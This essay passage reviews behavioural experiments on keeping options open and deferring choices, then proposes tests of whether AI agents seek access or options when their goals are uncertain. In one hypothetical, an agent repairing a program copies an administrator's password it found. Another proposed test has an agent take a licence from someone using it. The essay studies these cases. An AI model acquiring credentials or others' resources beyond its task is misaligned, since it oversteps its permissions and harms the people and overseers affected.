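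In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about decisions to share personal data. He offered 357 people a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they kept this private. They could decide at once, or a week later after receiving an email with more information about the website. The vouchers arrived at the same time either way. Deciding later reduced the value of both vouchers by $1 for one group, and deciding at once reduced it by $1 for another.

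| | Private voucher now | Public voucher now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Deciding later costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone compares the 14 percent who paid to decide later with the 10 percent who paid to lock in their privacy, and infers that people value flexibility more than commitment. He also cites the 61 percent who waited when deciding immediately cost $1. But waiting saved these people a dollar, so they didn't pay for flexibility.

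Cofone's experiment is better evidence that people will pay to get rid of a decision than that they will pay to keep it open. In the same table, counting both kinds of voucher, 39 percent of people gave up a dollar to decide at once, and 14 percent gave up a dollar to decide later. Most of the 39 percent took the public voucher, so they weren't protecting their privacy from a future temptation. They may just have wanted to be finished. Cofone suggests this about the group that faced no charge, and it seems to apply even more to people who paid.

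### Putting off a hard choice

A person who can't rank two options might want to postpone the decision. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used this idea to look for incomplete preferences in an experiment described in *Dissertation Abstract* (Danan, 2005). People chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit in a first session or wait for a second one, and they got a small bonus for committing in the first. Someone who was merely indifferent should have taken the bonus, so waiting showed a strict preference for deciding later.

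*Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete" because enough people gave up the bonus to wait until the second session. The amount of indecision was about the same for riskier and safer lotteries. But *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) points out that this conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a preference for flexibility. Kreps's diner would also have waited if she expected to know by the second session how much risk she wanted to take. Someone who expected to be just as undecided then would have had little reason to give up the bonus. So the results fit uncertain tastes at least as well as indecision.

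The two sessions were a week apart, which gave people time to change their minds. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes a later experiment without this delay, in which people who avoided a choice risked losing up to 10 percent of their earnings. The paper suggests that someone might still accept that risk because they have no favourite among the lotteries, or because finding their favourite is too much effort. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) had also made deferral costly, and let people change a choice they had already made if they paid even more.

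Cettolin and Riedl avoided the problem by not offering a delay. In each of 21 decisions, people could bet €15 on a ball from an urn with known numbers of red and black balls, bet on an urn with unknown numbers, or let a fair random device pick the urn. The known urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. A person who settled on one estimate for the unknown urn should have been indifferent between the urns at most once, but about half of the participants used the random device several times. Hardly anyone did so when a certain payment replaced the unknown urn.

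This is more convincing evidence of indecision, but these people responded to it by leaving the decision to chance, not by keeping their options open. Some of them may have liked the randomness itself, as Nora did when she tossed a coin to choose between steak and salad. Dean and McNeill cite an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which people even paid to randomise. Agranov and Ortoleva explained this as a form of hedging.

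People also put off decisions for reasons that have little to do with tastes or indecision. In seven experiments, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, found that people postponed important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting gave them no extra flexibility, and even when it cost money and had no material benefit. The effect disappeared only when one option was clearly better than the rest. People seem to use a rule of thumb that important decisions deserve more time, so someone who pays to delay a decision may not expect to learn anything by waiting.

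The same person may want more options on one menu and fewer on another. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, tested whether this depends on the items being comparable and on when any difficulty in comparing them would be resolved. They found that attitudes varied between menus depending on how the person ranked the items, which broadly fits their earlier theory of tentative and assertive incomparability. They also found some evidence that people judge a set as a whole by rules of thumb.

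### Doors that start to close

*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) provides the clearest evidence that people keep options open even when doing so isn't worth it. It used a computer game in which three doors led to three rooms, and each click inside a room paid a small random amount. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. In one version, the doors always stayed open. In the other, each click made the two unused doors shrink, and a door vanished for good after 15 clicks unless the player clicked on it.

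In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. The average payment was 3¢ in every room, although the players didn't know this. They switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors stayed open and 16.7 times when the doors could vanish. Switching cost them 8 percent of their possible earnings in the first case and 14 percent in the second.

Some of this might have been sensible exploration, since players who don't know what the rooms pay have a reason to keep them available. Shin and Ariely ran a second experiment with 105 people and gave some of them practice rounds or told them that the rooms paid the same on average. These players switched less overall, but the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. Players facing the threat were also more likely to visit a room, click once and go straight back, which used three clicks for a single payment.

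A third experiment, with 86 people, added a fee of 3¢ for each switch. The average number of switches fell from 10.8 to 6.7, though this drop could have been due to chance. Players still switched far more when doors could vanish (13.3 times) than when they couldn't (5.4 times).

In the last experiment, Shin and Ariely tried to separate a desire for flexibility from a dislike of losing things. They let some of the 91 players bring back a vanished door, for free or for a known fee. If players cared only about what they could do later, a door they could reopen for free should have been as good as one that never closed.

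| What happens to unused doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stay open | 6.1 |
| They vanish for good | 12.8 |
| They vanish, but reopening is free | 10.4 |
| They vanish, and reopening costs 6¢ | 13.0 |
| They vanish, and reopening costs 30¢ | 12.1 |

Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss mattered more than flexibility. The results from the group that could reopen doors for free support this, because about two thirds of the extra switching remained even though closing a door had no lasting effect. But each group had only about 18 people, too few to rule out that flexibility accounted for some of the other third. The players also knew throughout that they wanted money. They were uncertain about the rooms, not about their values, so Kreps's theory doesn't explain why they kept going back.

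### Why acquiring access is weak evidence

Similar problems arise when we observe an AI system. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to repair a program, and the agent copies an administrator's password it finds along the way. It may have copied the password to help with the repair. In that case it would be like Alice when she pays to add steak to a menu of fish, because it has one known goal and has found a better way to achieve it. Or it may have copied the password because its training rewarded agents that gathered access early, whether or not they later needed it. Neither explanation involves uncertain values. To find out whether uncertainty made a difference, we would need to see what the same agent did on the same task when it knew exactly what it would be asked to do.

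We can't determine whether an agent prefers flexibility just by measuring its empowerment. An agent can finish a task with many possible futures available because the task happened to lead there, without having given anything up for them. We also can't tell from a high score whether the agent expected to learn anything about its goal.

In the simulations discussed so far, the designers gave each AI its objective and any rule for acting on uncertainty. The results therefore also don't show whether a trained system with unsettled goals would start giving up other benefits for more options without such a rule.

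### A test with two archives

An experimenter could test this by keeping the task fixed and changing only what the agent will learn about its goal. Suppose a language-model agent has to write one report using one archive. It already has access to an archive of statistics and can pay for access to an archive of interviews. There is a 0.7 chance that its goal is a statistical report and a 0.3 chance that its goal is a collection of personal stories. A report that meets the goal scores 100, and any other scores 0.

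| What the agent knows about its goal | Most it should pay for the interviews |
|---|---|
| It knows from the start that the goal is statistics | 0 |
| It will learn the goal after buying access but before writing | 30 |
| It will learn the goal only after writing | 0 |
| Both goals count, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 |

The experimenter could vary the price between runs to find the point at which the agent stops buying. The important comparison is between the second and third rows, which have the same goals and probabilities. If the agent pays about 30 in the second row and nothing in the others, it values options because it expects to learn its goal. If it pays 10 in every row, it has a general liking for access or a habit of collecting it. The fourth row tests whether having two goals is enough by itself to make the agent buy.

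Shin and Ariely's last experiment suggests a further check. The agent could start with both archives and lose the interviews unless it pays to keep them, but be able to recover them later for free. If it pays anyway, it is reacting to the loss itself, because losing the interviews would not limit what it can do later.

The agent has to give up something that matters to it in exchange for access, and points may not. Using up some of its steps could be better, so that choosing access leaves it fewer for writing the report. The experimenter should also avoid presenting the choice as a puzzle with stated probabilities, because a model could then give the textbook answer without behaving that way in ordinary work. It would be better to let the agent estimate the probabilities from past assignments, and to repeat the test with many different tasks.

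A more serious limitation is that an agent whose single settled goal is to follow instructions would also pay up to 30 in the second row, since it is uncertain only about what the instructions will be. A second test would therefore have to use questions on which the model's own values are unsettled. For example, the model could decide which charities will be eligible for a donation, then read moral arguments about how much animals' suffering matters, and then choose one charity. A comparison group would read something irrelevant instead. Both groups would get the same facts about what each charity achieves, so the arguments could change only how the model weighs those facts.

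This test is easier to run on AI systems than on people. Ahn and Sarver's method requires watching repeated choices, and people remember what they chose before, but an experimenter can restart a model from the same point hundreds of times. If the arguments lead the model to choose a different charity in 30 percent of runs, but it never pays to keep that charity eligible, it has failed to foresee that its choice would change. If it pays but never uses the option, it keeps the option for some other reason. A model's choices also vary between runs because it picks words partly at random, so the experimenter would have to subtract the changes that occur in the comparison group.

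The archive test could also show whether an agent would take options from others. In one version, the agent could buy a spare licence for the interviews. In another, it would pay the same price but have to take the licence from someone who was using it. If the agent takes the licence more often when it expects to learn its goal before writing than when it doesn't, its uncertainty is leading it to reduce another person's options. If it buys the spare licence but leaves the other person's alone, it values flexibility, but another of its values limits what it will do to get it.
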